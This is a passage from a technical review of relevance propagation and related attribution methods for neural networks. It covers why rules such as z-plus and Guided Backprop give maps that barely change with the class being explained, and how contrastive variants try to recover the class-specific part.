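The same estimate explains why the z rule doesn't converge at any width. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) treats the z, z-plus and alpha-beta rules as one rule whose weights may vary from neuron to neuron. In the z rule, a neuron's alpha is the sum of its positive contributions divided by its activation (leaving out the bias). The neuron with contributions 3, 1 and −1 has positive contributions that sum to 4 and an activation of 3, so its alpha is 4/3 and its beta is 1/3.

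If a neuron has $N$ random contributions, the positive ones add up to about $0.4N$, but the negative ones cancel most of this, leaving an activation of around $\sqrt N$. Its alpha is then about $0.4\sqrt N$, or 9 for 512 inputs. Inserting this into the formula gives a factor of about 1 for every width. The z rule therefore raises alpha and beta just enough in wider layers to offset the additional averaging, which a fixed alpha of 2 cannot do.

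### The cost in noise

A large alpha preserves more information about the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that alpha-5 beta-4 also produced noisier maps. Binder and colleagues found a similar drawback in occlusion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. When beta was too high, maps became less faithful to the network's output on ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny.

In their main experiment, Binder and colleagues made noisy copies of an image and compared the average map of 25 copies with that of another 25. After they scaled the averages to equal length, the typical distance between them was 2.2 to 2.5 times as large for alpha-2 beta-1 as for z-plus on the three networks. On ResNet-50, alpha-2 beta-1 was no more stable than the squared gradient. Gibaru and Nyiri tried a much smaller disturbance on VGG-16, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. It changed the z rule's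 map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06% to 0.11%.

The z-plus rule's stability and its class insensitivity have the same cause. The rule divides by a sum of many positive terms, which hardly changes when one term does, and spreads each neuron's relevance over many inputs. This averages out both the noise and the difference between two classes. Low noise is therefore a poor argument for a rule unless one also checks how its maps respond to the class.

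### How DeepLIFT keeps its streams connected

DeepLIFT explains the change in a logit between the image $x$ and a reference image $x^0$, such as a blurred copy or an image of zeros. It passes finite differences backward rather than the derivatives that gradient methods use. For class $k$, the relevance at the output is $f_k(x) - f_k(x^0)$.

Like the two-stream version of the alpha-beta rule, it handles positive and negative relevance separately but lets them interact. In a linear layer, the positive stream at an input whose value has risen above the reference is

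$$r^{+}_{\text{below}} = (W^+)^\top r^{+}_{\text{above}} + (W^-)^\top r^{-}_{\text{above}} ,$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. The second term carries relevance from the negative stream into the positive one. The rule for the negative stream is analogous.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange matters by removing it. In the altered version, the positive stream used only $W^+$ and the negative stream only $W^-$. The positive stream then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices, as in the z-plus rule. The negative stream passes through a chain of non-positive matrices, and because the product of two such matrices is non-negative, this chain should converge as well. In theory, both streams therefore lose class information. In the experiment, the altered version converged about as fast as z-plus.

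This is the best evidence that separating the signs causes the failure, because the experiment changes only one component of a method. The altered version fails even though its backward pass still contains negative numbers. To prevent the failure, these numbers must be able to flow into the positive stream and cancel part of it. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this kind of exchange might repair the other rules.

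### PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution converges in the measurements, but nobody has proved that it must. It assumes that the input $h$ of a layer is a mixture of signal and noise, and estimates from the data which direction carries the signal for each neuron. For a neuron with weights $w$ and inputs with covariance matrix $\operatorname{cov}[h]$, this direction is

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[h]\, w}{w^\top \operatorname{cov}[h]\, w} .$$

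The related method PatternNet propagates relevance with these directions in place of the weights. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix, as in each step of power iteration, turns it toward the direction in which the data vary most. The directions of all neurons in a layer therefore become similar, which explains why PatternNet converges. In almost every layer of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the matrix of directions was more than six times the second largest.

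PatternAttribution multiplies each direction by the weights, entry by entry. Sixt and colleagues could not derive a result for it because the theory of such products was too weak. They found that the leading singular value is larger relative to the others in these matrices than in the plain weights, and that the alignment between consecutive layers strengthens this dominance in some places. This explanation is tentative because they had only one set of directions to examine, but the cosines clearly show the convergence.

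### Different rules in different layers

Because the z rule preserves the class and z-plus suppresses noise, many researchers combine them. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) reports that this combination had become standard practice without anyone measuring its benefits. The composite strategy uses the z rule or the epsilon rule in the dense layers near the output, and the alpha-beta rule with an alpha of 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers. At the input it often uses a flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

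The effect is visible in VGG-16's maps for a picture of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog. When a single rule handled all layers, the maps for the two animals highlighted much the same areas, whereas the composite maps highlighted the right animal. The z rule also did badly as a single rule. Its maps don't converge, but they were so noisy that the difference between the classes was hard to see.

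For a quantitative test, they computed the share of all positive relevance that falls inside the box around an object:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{\text{area of the image}}{\text{area of the box}} .$$

The weighted version $\mu_w$ corrects for object size, so a uniform map scores 1. They first checked that the networks relied on the objects. Painting over an object lowered the score for its class more than painting over the background did. They then applied the measure to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16 and to about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs with CaffeNet. They conclude that the composite strategy improves both localization and discrimination between classes.

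The ImageNet part of this test can't support the second claim, because each picture has only one labeled class. The PASCAL VOC part is better evidence because many of its photographs show several classes, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues scored each class separately, for about 15,000 cases. If two classes have the same map and their boxes don't overlap, their values of $\mu$ add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.5.

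Sixt and colleagues examined composite maps with the randomization test and with CSC, for alphas of 1 and 2. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but the change looked like a local rescaling, in which some regions became stronger and others weaker while the structure inside each region stayed the same. The cosines explain why, since random vectors didn't align in the dense layers, where the z rule applies, but began to align as soon as they reached the convolutional layers.

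The dense layers of VGG-16 pass 25,088 relevance values down to the convolutional layers, one for each of 512 channels at each of 49 locations. If relevance then converges within each location, the lower layers keep little more than the 49 totals. Changing the class can still change whether the cat's side of the picture is brighter than the dog's, but not whether the whiskers or the stripes stand out within the cat. The fine detail in a composite map may therefore look like evidence for "tiger cat" when the same region would show it for any other class.

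On ResNet-50, the composite strategy didn't remove the global convergence, because the 3×3 convolutions on the small last feature map also mix the location totals. Rao and colleagues got good grid scores with a composite rule on the deeper ResNet-152, but the two findings are compatible because the grid score is too coarse to measure class-specific detail. No one has tested both measures on the same residual network.

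### The gamma rule in current use

Composite rules are still the norm. Sarpong and Commey describe them as more faithful in practice than any single rule. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the gamma rule is the usual choice for images, and its main drawback is that users have to adjust the parameters, or the mixture of rules, for each dataset.

The values of gamma in use differ by orders of magnitude. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) sets gamma to 0.25 almost everywhere and to 0.05 in the convolutional layers of one family of networks. Binder and colleagues used 100 and 1,000. In their SwinV2-Tiny example, 10 was too low and 1,000 was appropriate. They also offer a variant that tunes gamma automatically.

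One can translate these values into alpha and beta to see what they imply for convergence. In a neuron whose positive and negative contributions are equally large, the gamma rule acts like an alpha-beta rule with

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac1\gamma, \qquad \beta = \frac1\gamma .$$

A gamma of 0.25 corresponds to alpha-5 beta-4, a gamma of 1 to alpha-2 beta-1, and a gamma of 100 to an alpha of 1.01, which is practically the z-plus rule. These alphas are upper limits for ReLU networks without biases, because a neuron is active only if its positive contributions are larger than its negative ones, which brings alpha closer to 1.

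In such a network, the gamma rule should therefore converge at least about as strongly as alpha-2 beta-1 when gamma is 1 or more, while at 0.25 its convergence should depend on the width of the layers. This prediction comes from the estimate above and has not been confirmed with CSC. It suggests that two maps made with the gamma rule can differ greatly in how much they reveal about the class, so readers need to know which gamma a paper used.

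The prediction doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because their hidden values can be negative. Binder and colleagues amplify positive contributions, so their rule approaches a non-negative matrix as gamma grows. *HiLRP* instead amplifies positive weights, which still give negative contributions when multiplied by negative activations, so its matrix keeps negative entries however large gamma is.

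### Rules for transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector called a token. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, and the weights come from a softmax over products of activations. The classical rules don't suit the softmax, the products of two activations, or the layers that normalize each token. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives separate rules for these operations. It uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, and passes relevance through normalization layers unchanged.

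*HiLRP* extends the approach to transformers that merge patches as they go deeper. It treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the vectors being averaged. In a comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, this rule retained 0.82 of the relevance, while the Taylor expansion retained 0.29.

It isn't clear whether such rules converge. In a convolutional network, relevance mixes slowly across the image, which helps preserve the location totals. Attention can move relevance between any two places in a single layer, so the totals are less protected. But the linear layers usually keep negative relevance, and skip connections around every block slow the mixing. Only measurements can settle this, and the published evaluations mostly measure other things.

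Nishankar and colleagues rely mainly on conservation and on agreement with Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of visible regions. They make a good case that a broken method can still get good localization scores. When they applied AttnLRP to Swin-B without suitable rules for its patch merging, the relevance at the input was three times the logit, and on four other networks it was zero, but the brightest point still usually lay on the object. But checking conservation doesn't detect rank collapse, because the z-plus rule can conserve relevance perfectly and still give every class the same map.

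They also ran class-sensitivity probes and a weight-randomization test, and report that the maps depend on the learned weights. The main paper gives no figures for either. It warns that most test images contain one large object, so when the network confuses two classes, the same object usually supports both.

Nishankar and colleagues' most suggestive evidence is an example with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Changing the caption changes the quantity that the map explains, much as changing the class does. For pictures of a koala, a panda and an owl, the matching caption put more positive relevance on the animal than "a photo of a car" did. A completely collapsed rule could have changed only the map's overall strength. But they use only three pictures, don't measure how much the two maps for each picture differ, and present the example only as an illustration.

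Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Does Explainability Transfer* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, but it includes AttnLRP on only one of them and explains only the predicted class. It measures faithfulness, localization, robustness, sparseness and computing time. *Revisiting LRP* (2025), which adds relevance for the position of each patch, reports occlusion results for both the predicted class and the true class. These classes are the same whenever the network is right, and the test scores each map separately without comparing maps for different classes.

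*Playing the network backward* measures something closer to convergence by comparing how the backward paths are distributed in a trained network and in one with randomized weights. The distributions differed clearly even where the resulting maps looked alike. This is consistent with relevance taking different routes through the upper layers and ending at the same pixels. The backward pass contains information about the weights that is missing from the map, because the map records only where the paths end.

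Gibaru and Nyiri report that rules differ in how much their maps depend on the class being explained. Their comparison uses the old VGG-16, though, so it doesn't settle the question for transformers.

Gibaru and Nyiri also propose a rule that sends a share $\alpha$ of a neuron's relevance to its positive contributions and the rest to its negative ones, with a larger $\alpha$ for more active neurons. It had the highest faithfulness score of the rules they tested on the newer network ConvNeXt-Tiny. But both shares are positive, so its propagation matrix has no negative entries on a ReLU network, and the argument for rank-one convergence applies to it as it does to z-plus.

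No one appears to have published CSC values for the gamma rule or for any transformer rule. Measuring them would take only a few extra backward passes per image. On a transformer, though, one would have to compare the relevance of whole images as well as of single tokens, because attention mixes the two.

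## Other explanations of the insensitivity

Gu and colleagues explained the near-identical maps two years before anyone connected them with products of non-negative matrices, and other explanations have followed. Some contradict rank-one convergence, while others describe the same averaging in different terms.

### ReLU masks and pooling switches

Gu and colleagues first considered whether deep Taylor decomposition loses the class because it keeps only first-order terms. They proved that including all the higher-order terms gives the same propagation rules, so this couldn't be the cause. They then blamed two kinds of on-off information from the forward pass: which neurons are active (the ReLU masks) and which input wins in each max-pooling window (the pooling switches). Their argument has four steps:

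1. Relevance reaches only active neurons, and only the largest input in each pooling window.
2. The masks and switches come from the forward pass, so they are the same for every class.
3. The same neurons therefore receive non-zero relevance whichever class one explains, all the way down to the pixels.
4. The visible pattern in a map is the set of pixels with non-zero relevance, so the maps for all classes look alike.

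Step 3 is only roughly true. Under the z-plus rule, a neuron with a negative weight for "cat" gets no relevance from that class, so the relevance for two classes can start from quite different sets of neurons. But one layer down, almost every active neuron has a positive connection to at least one neuron in each set.

The main gap in the argument is in step 4. The maps (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) are non-zero at the same pixels but highlight different ones. Gu and colleagues allow that the values may differ slightly between classes, but their argument gives no reason why the difference should be slight.

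The account is easy to test because other methods use the same masks and switches. One of them is DeconvNet, a predecessor of Guided Backprop that sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, regardless of which neurons were active in the forward pass.

| Method | Uses ReLU masks | Uses pooling switches | Discards on the way back | Map changes with the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
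| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| z rule | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| z-plus rule | Yes | Yes | Negative contributions | Hardly |
| Guided Backprop | Yes | Yes | Negative relevance | Hardly |
| DeconvNet | No | Yes | Negative relevance | Hardly |

The last column varies with whether a method discards negative terms, not with its masks or switches. Sixt and colleagues explicitly reject the mask account, and their random-logit test supports them because gradient maps changed with the class. Their altered version of DeepLIFT is an even clearer test, because separating its positive and negative streams makes the relevance vectors collapse while leaving the ReLUs and pooling layers unchanged.

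Gu and colleagues would dispute the table's first row, because they extend their account to the plain gradient, citing earlier work that found its maps similar for all classes. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) measured the L2 distance between maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. On VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backprop or DeconvNet, with both trained and random weights. Noise in the gradient maps may inflate the distance, but if the masks determined the map, each image's two maps should have matched despite the noise.

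The masks and switches help explain why the maps vary from image to image, but they can't account for the maps' insensitivity to class.

### Guided Backprop recovers the picture

Nie and colleagues proposed that Guided Backprop and DeconvNet mostly reconstruct the input image. They proved this for a small network whose weights are all independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The network applies $N$ filters $w_i$ to patches $y_j$ of the image, followed by a ReLU and a dense layer whose weight $v_{ijk}$ connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $k$.

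Guided Backprop sets negative values of $v_{ijk}$ to zero and skips the filters that didn't respond. If there are many filters, the average over them is close to its expected value, so the method returns for patch $j$

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, v_{ijk})\, w_i\, \mathbf 1[w_i^\top y_j > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert} .$$

The first factor is the average of the rectified class weights, which is the same number for every class. The second factor is the average of the filters that responded. These filters all have a positive dot product with the patch, so averaging them cancels their components perpendicular to the patch and leaves only the patch's direction. The map is therefore roughly the picture, with the contrast evened out between patches, for every class.

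For the plain gradient, the first factor would be the average of the unrectified weights, which is zero, so the picture cancels and only noise is left. Setting negative values to zero therefore both makes the picture appear and removes the class information.

The number of filters needed grows with the patch size. For 3×3 patches of a color image, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a dense network, each neuron takes the whole image as input, so recovery should be much harder. This matches the experiments, in which a dense network with 70,000 hidden neurons, on an image reduced to 64×64 pixels, recovered the image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet produced only noise in the small random network until Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer, which suggests that the pooling switches supply the image information it needs.

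Trained weights aren't independent random draws, so Nie and colleagues use another argument for trained networks. They compared the weights of two neurons in the first dense layer of VGG-16 and found very similar histograms. From this they infer that every neuron in that layer sends back nearly the same picture $F(x)$. If $v_{mk}$ is the relevance that neuron $m$ receives from class $k$, the map for the class is

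$$\sum_m \max(0, v_{mk})\, F(x) = \Big(\sum_m \max(0, v_{mk})\Big) F(x) ,$$

so the class controls only the scale. This is the same structure as a rank-one matrix, but the inference behind it is weak. A histogram doesn't record which input each weight belongs to. Shuffling a neuron's weights would leave its histogram unchanged while making it respond to something else.

Their tests on partly trained networks give better support. They kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to the last group of convolutional layers and randomized the layers above. Guided Backprop's maps looked almost the same as with full training, so the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the picture disappear. In another test, a tiny perturbation made the network label a panda as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backprop map hardly changed.

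### Alignment with the input

Nie and colleagues did not analyze relevance propagation. Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to it by asking what Guided Backprop and the z-plus rule have in common. They measure how closely a map $R$ follows the image $x$ by the cosine between them, which they call input alignment:

$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert} .$$

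They then define a negative filtering rule as a gradient-like backward step that deletes some terms and thereby increases the inner product between the result and the layer's input activations. In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs 3, 1 and 2 and weights 1, 1 and −0.5, the plain gradient is the weight vector, and its inner product with the inputs is 3. Deleting the negative weight raises the inner product to 4 and the cosine from 0.53 to 0.76.

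Zheng and colleagues show that Guided Backprop, the related method RectGrad and the z-plus rule all fit the definition. For z-plus they ignore the denominator, arguing that software rescales the map anyway. But each neuron has a different denominator, and rescaling the whole map can't correct for those differences, so the result holds only approximately for z-plus.

Their theory consists of two theorems, both about networks with one hidden layer:

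- **Theorem 1.** Suppose that the weights are random and independent with mean zero, that their distribution favors no direction, and that there are enough hidden neurons. Then any negative filtering rule gives a map that is approximately the input, after scaling both to the same length.
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose that the hidden neurons' weight vectors all have the same length and are orthogonal to one another. Starting the backward step from relevance proportional to the hidden activations then gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as starting from independent random relevance.

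The second theorem is needed because the first can't be applied repeatedly, layer by layer. The proof of the first theorem requires the relevance to be independent of the activations, and after one filtered step it no longer is. The second theorem suggests that this dependence improves the alignment between them. If filtering in the upper layers has turned the relevance toward the activations, the two should align even better in the next layer down.

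A short calculation shows why. Let the weight vectors have length one, and let $A_i = w_i^\top x$ be the activations of the active neurons. Relevance $r$ on these neurons gives the map $R = \sum_i r_i w_i$, and since the $w_i$ are orthogonal,

$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\sum_i r_i A_i}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert} \le \frac{\lVert A\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} .$$

The two sides are equal when $r$ is proportional to $A$, so no other starting vector does better.

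The conditions of the two theorems are hard to meet together. The approximation in Theorem 1 needs many more neurons than inputs, but the other theorem needs orthogonal weight vectors, and a layer can't have more of those than it has inputs. In the first layer of VGG-16, each of the 64 filters has 27 inputs, so the filters can't all be orthogonal. In the second layer, each of the 64 filters has 576 inputs, so there are too few filters for an accurate recovery. The case for deep networks therefore relies mainly on experiments.

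### The alignment experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer-by-layer part of the theory with VGG-16 on ImageNet images. They applied a filtering rule in the top layers and the plain gradient in the rest, then moved the boundary down one layer at a time. For Guided Backprop, RectGrad and z-plus, the final map aligned better with the input as more layers used the filtering rule. Using a layer's activations as its relevance gave the best alignment, as Theorem 2 suggests. Alignment was much weaker in the trained network than in a random one, and the trained network's weight vectors were less orthogonal and varied more in length.

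They also compared three ways of drawing random weights:

| Distribution of the weights | Favors no direction | Alignment with the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Yes | Good |
| Uniform on a ring | Yes | About as good |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 for each weight | No | Much worse, with distorted colors |

Zheng and colleagues count this against Nie and colleagues, whose theorem assumes Gaussian weights. But that assumption is part of a sufficient condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that other distributions do worse. The newer theorem covers more cases, but that doesn't make the older one wrong.

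Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that maps survive randomization because large activations remain the main contributors. Zheng and colleagues also tested this argument on the trained VGG-16. They started the backward pass at a chosen layer, once from the largest 10% of its activations and once from the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. The two maps clearly differed when the pass started at a low layer. At higher layers the difference shrank to zero, and both maps approached the original one. Large activations therefore aren't necessary for these maps to be stable.

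The result is also good evidence for rank-one convergence, although Zheng and colleagues don't present it that way. The two starting vectors have no neuron in common, so when scaled to the same total, they are as far apart as two non-negative vectors can be. If both still produce the same map, the layers in between have erased the difference. But both groups of neurons are probably spread over the whole image, so the test provides little evidence about whether relevance that starts in one corner would stay there.

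### Whether removing weights refutes the rank-one account

One of Zheng and colleagues' two objections to rank-one convergence is that it doesn't cover Guided Backprop and RectGrad. This is correct, and Sixt and colleagues themselves say that Guided Backprop fails in a different way and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

The other objection comes from the weight-removal experiment. Maps that had survived randomization lost much of their content when most of the top layers' weights were removed. Zheng and colleagues take the rank-one account to imply that no change in the top layers can affect the map. This reading is understandable, because Sixt and colleagues describe the maps as independent of the later layers, but in a real network that independence holds only to the extent that the intact lower layers have converged. The following analysis is an inference from the formulas,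 not a published result.

The loss of content suggests that the product of the intact layers was not very close to rank one. This is likely because mixing between locations is slow in convolutional layers, so the upper layers still partly determine how much relevance each location receives.

A dense layer with random weights still gives every location with strong activations a share of the relevance. Keeping only 0.25% of the 25,088 inputs to VGG-16's first dense layer leaves about 63, or little more than one for each of the 49 locations, and some of those inputs will be inactive. Many locations then receive no relevance, and the layers below mix relevance between locations too slowly to make up for this.

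Removal can also violate the theorem's conditions, because a neuron that has lost all its positive contributions has a column of zeros, which the theorem excludes. But the surviving neurons in the dense layer all use the same few inputs, so their columns still overlap. The damaged network could therefore give nearly the same map for every class, even though that map differs from the original. Comparing the maps for two classes after the removal would test this, but Zheng and colleagues only compare maps from before and after the removal.

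### The direction to which the product converges

The rank-one theorem implies that all seeds lead to the same pattern, but it doesn't determine what that pattern looks like. Input alignment can explain the pattern's appearance, at least for random weights. This explanation is also an inference, though it takes only one step.

Suppose that a layer has many inputs and many neurons, with independent weights from one distribution, and that the relevance from above is spread over many of these neurons. Under the z-plus rule, an input's share from a neuron is $a_j w_{jk}^+$ divided by the neuron's total. In a wide layer, these totals are all about equal. Summing over the neurons replaces $w_{jk}^+$ by its average, which is the same for every input, and leaves

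$$R_j \approx \frac{a_j}{\sum_i a_i} \sum_k R_k .$$

With input activations of 3, 1 and 2, the shares would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. A single neuron may assign no relevance to an input because its weight is negative, as the example neuron did with its third input. Other neurons have positive weights for that input, so it still receives its share when relevance is summed over the neurons.

The formula combines both explanations. It keeps only the total relevance from above, not its pattern, as in rank-one convergence, and distributes that total in proportion to the activations, as in input alignment. If this repeats down to the pixels, the map resembles whatever the first layers respond to.

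Training makes some inputs useful to many neurons and others to few, so the average positive weight is no longer the same for every input. The common pattern then differs from the activations, which is consistent with the weaker alignment in the trained network. The columns can still become parallel because they only need to overlap.

Alignment with the image doesn't by itself establish class insensitivity. Two maps that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the image can be 52 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62 between them. Trained networks have lower alignment, so their maps can differ more. The contraction bound directly limits the difference between two classes, which makes it the better tool for z-plus. Alignment may explain the insensitivity of Guided Backprop, to which the bound doesn't apply.

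Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which input information the network uses, not how much each pixel matters. To study mistakes, they insert the activations of successive layers as relevance. For a photograph of a loupe that the network labeled as a tub, color and background faded from layer to layer, while a drain and a human figure became dominant. This can help locate the layer where an error arises. But activations don't depend on the class being explained, so the pictures show what each layer retained and can't by themselves show why the network preferred "tub" to "loupe".

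### Bounds that do not depend on the size of the weights

Another explanation comes from the analysis of averaged maps that Binder and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026. Rank-one convergence occurs as layers are added for a single image, but in their analysis "convergence" means that the average map settles as maps from more altered copies of an image are averaged, for example copies with different brightness or added noise. The averages for "cat" and "dog" can both settle quickly while remaining completely different from each other.

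Their main tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $m$ independent values can be from its expected value. If one pixel's relevance always lies in a range of width $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most

$$B \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

For a seed with non-negative entries that sum to one and a network with $n$ layers, they prove these widths:

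| Rule | Width of the range, $B$ |
| --- | --- |
| z-plus | $1$ |
| alpha-beta, β > 0 | $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$ |
| Gradient | Proportional to the product of the layers' weight norms |

The first two contain no weights. Binder and colleagues argue that this makes relevance propagation robust to large weights, and that this robustness explains why its maps change so little in the top-down randomization test.

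That conclusion doesn't follow, because limiting the size of the values doesn't limit how much they can change. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within the range for z-plus, yet they don't overlap. A network whose layers only reorder their neurons would satisfy the bound and preserve the class perfectly. The bound is also independent of the weights for large values of beta, where convergence weakens, so this independence doesn't distinguish the class-insensitive rules from the others.

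Binder and colleagues' bound on singular values has the same problem. They prove that no singular value of a z-plus propagation matrix with $R$ outputs exceeds $\sqrt R$. But rank-one convergence depends on the ratio between the largest and second-largest singular values, and an upper limit on both does not determine that ratio.

Even for averages, the guarantee is loose. With the z-plus rule, 25 copies and 95% confidence, it only limits the error for a single pixel to 0.27 of the total relevance, which is far more than one pixel in a photograph usually receives. The experiments are more informative, but their results depend heavily on scale. On ResNet-50 with altered colors, two averages of 25 maps were about 1,250 times as far apart for the squared gradient as for z-plus. After scaling the averages to equal length, the factor was 2.1, so most of the raw difference came from the size of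 the values, not their pattern.

### What the failure means for deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, conclude that the theory behind the z-plus rule could not prevent the rule from losing the class, because the theory leaves the choice of root points almost free.

They distinguish two cases. If the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the whole decomposition of a ReLU network reduces to

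$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f_c(x) \odot (x - \tilde x) ,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the root point at the input, $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input. The gradient depends on the weights of every layer and on the class, so this version of the theory gives class-sensitive maps.

The root points of the z-plus rule change with the input, so the relevance contains an additional term with the derivative of the root point. Deep Taylor decomposition hardly restricts this derivative, and Sixt and Landgraf show that one can choose it to justify any map. The theory thus permits maps whether or not they depend on the class, so deriving a rule from it is no evidence that the rule explains the network's decision.

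The CLEVR-XAI benchmark paper raised a practical objection to the rank-one account. Its network answered questions about pictures of simple objects, and the z-plus maps highlighted the objects each question was about very well. The paper suggested that the collapse might matter only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps under two changes. When they explained a wrong answer from the same category, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", the map did not visibly change. When they kept the picture and asked a different question, the map highlighted other regions.

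The difference comes from the architecture, which combines the features at every pair of 64 image locations with a numerical representation of the question. A new question therefore changes the activations and the propagation matrices, while a different answer changes only the seed. The maps can highlight the right object because the network has already used the question to select it in the forward pass.

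A benchmark that varies the questions but explains only the correct answers can't detect this failure. Sixt and Landgraf warn that the failure would matter in practice if someone fine-tuned only the final layers for a new task, because the z-plus map would stay the same even if the network gave different answers.

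## Subtracting the map of the other classes

If the z-plus maps for two classes agree almost everywhere, only the small difference between them depends on the class. Contrastive methods try to isolate that difference by subtracting a map that represents the alternatives from the map for the class in question. Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea together with Excitation Backprop in 2016, and Gu and colleagues adapted it to relevance propagation two years later.

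### Negating the last layer's weights

For an output neuron such as "elephant", Zhang and colleagues imagine a twin called "non-elephant", whose weights are the same numbers with opposite signs. Inputs that excite one of the two neurons inhibit the other. Both neurons sit on top of the same network, so their backward passes differ only in the last layer. With $e_c$ for a seed that has a 1 in class $c$'s position and zeros elsewhere, the contrastive map is

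$$R = M_1^+ \cdots M_{n-1}^+\,\big(M_n^+ - M_n^-\big)\, e_c .$$

The matrix $M_n^-$ divides relevance among the negative contributions, as the z-plus rule does after the signs are flipped. The backward pass is linear, so one can subtract in the last layer and propagate the result once instead of computing two complete maps. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer and set the negative values there to zero.

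In effect, the last layer follows an alpha-beta rule with alpha and beta both equal to 1, which violates the usual condition $\alpha-\beta=1$. The example neuron with contributions 3, 1 and −1 and a relevance of 12 would pass on 9, 3 and −12, which add up to zero. Since the lower layers conserve relevance, the total stays at zero down to the input. Some values must therefore be positive, unless the two maps are identical.

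For a network like GoogLeNet, with global average pooling before a single dense layer, the contrast in the last convolutional layer has a simple form. Let $a_k(p)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at location $p$, and $w_k$ the class's weight for that channel. The contrast at $p$ is proportional to

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{w_k^+}{S^+} - \frac{|w_k^-|}{S^-}\right) a_k(p) ,$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sizes of the class's total positive and negative contributions. Without the two denominators, this would be the class activation map (CAM), a simpler method that weights each channel by the class's output weight. The class information in the contrastive map thus comes from the signed weights of the last layer, and the z-plus rule only carries it further down.

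### Two forms of contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues observe that pixels on prominent edges receive high relevance for every class, so high relevance alone doesn't show that a pixel is evidence for "zebra". A pixel that is evidence for "zebra" should receive more relevance in the zebra map than in the maps for other classes. To find such pixels, they compare the zebra map with the map of a virtual class, "non-zebra", which they construct in two ways.

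The version they call CLRP1 takes the zebra's logit and spreads it evenly over all the other classes. With $y_c$ for the logit and $K$ for the number of classes, the seed of the virtual class is

$$s_{\text{dual}} = \frac{y_c}{K-1} \sum_{c' \ne c} e_{c'} .$$

CLRP2 negates the weights of the last layer, as Zhang and colleagues do, and sends the full logit through the negated neuron. In both versions, the final map keeps only the positive part of the difference:

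$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}) .$$

Apart from the factor $y_c$ and the fact that it continues to the pixels, CLRP2 is the same as contrastive Excitation Backprop.

CLRP1 compares the zebra with an average of the other classes and never uses the zebra's own negative weights in the last layer. CLRP2 uses those weights but leaves out the other classes. CLRP1 doesn't work for hidden neurons, because the other neurons in a hidden layer don't represent the opposite of the one being explained. CLRP2 does, so Gu and colleagues used it for the eight neurons they examined with the toyshop picture. The plain maps had been almost identical, but the contrastive maps picked out a lion, a gorilla, a monkey, an elephant's eye, a bird and a panda, and a tiger for both of the last two neurons.

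The clipping works as intended only when the logit is positive. If the logit is negative, every value in the difference changes sign, and the clipped map shows the pixels that count less for the class than for its opposite. This rarely matters for a network's top predictions, but it could mislead someone asking why the network rejected a class.

### Why the shared part cancels

Let $B$ be the backward product of a network that conserves relevance, so that each of its columns sums to one. Choose any vector $c$ that also sums to one, for example the average column, and write

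$$B = c\,\mathbf 1^\top + E .$$

The first term puts the shared column $c$ in every position, and $E$ holds each column's deviation from it. The columns of $E$ sum to zero. For a seed $s$, the map is

$$B s = (\mathbf 1^\top s)\, c + E s .$$

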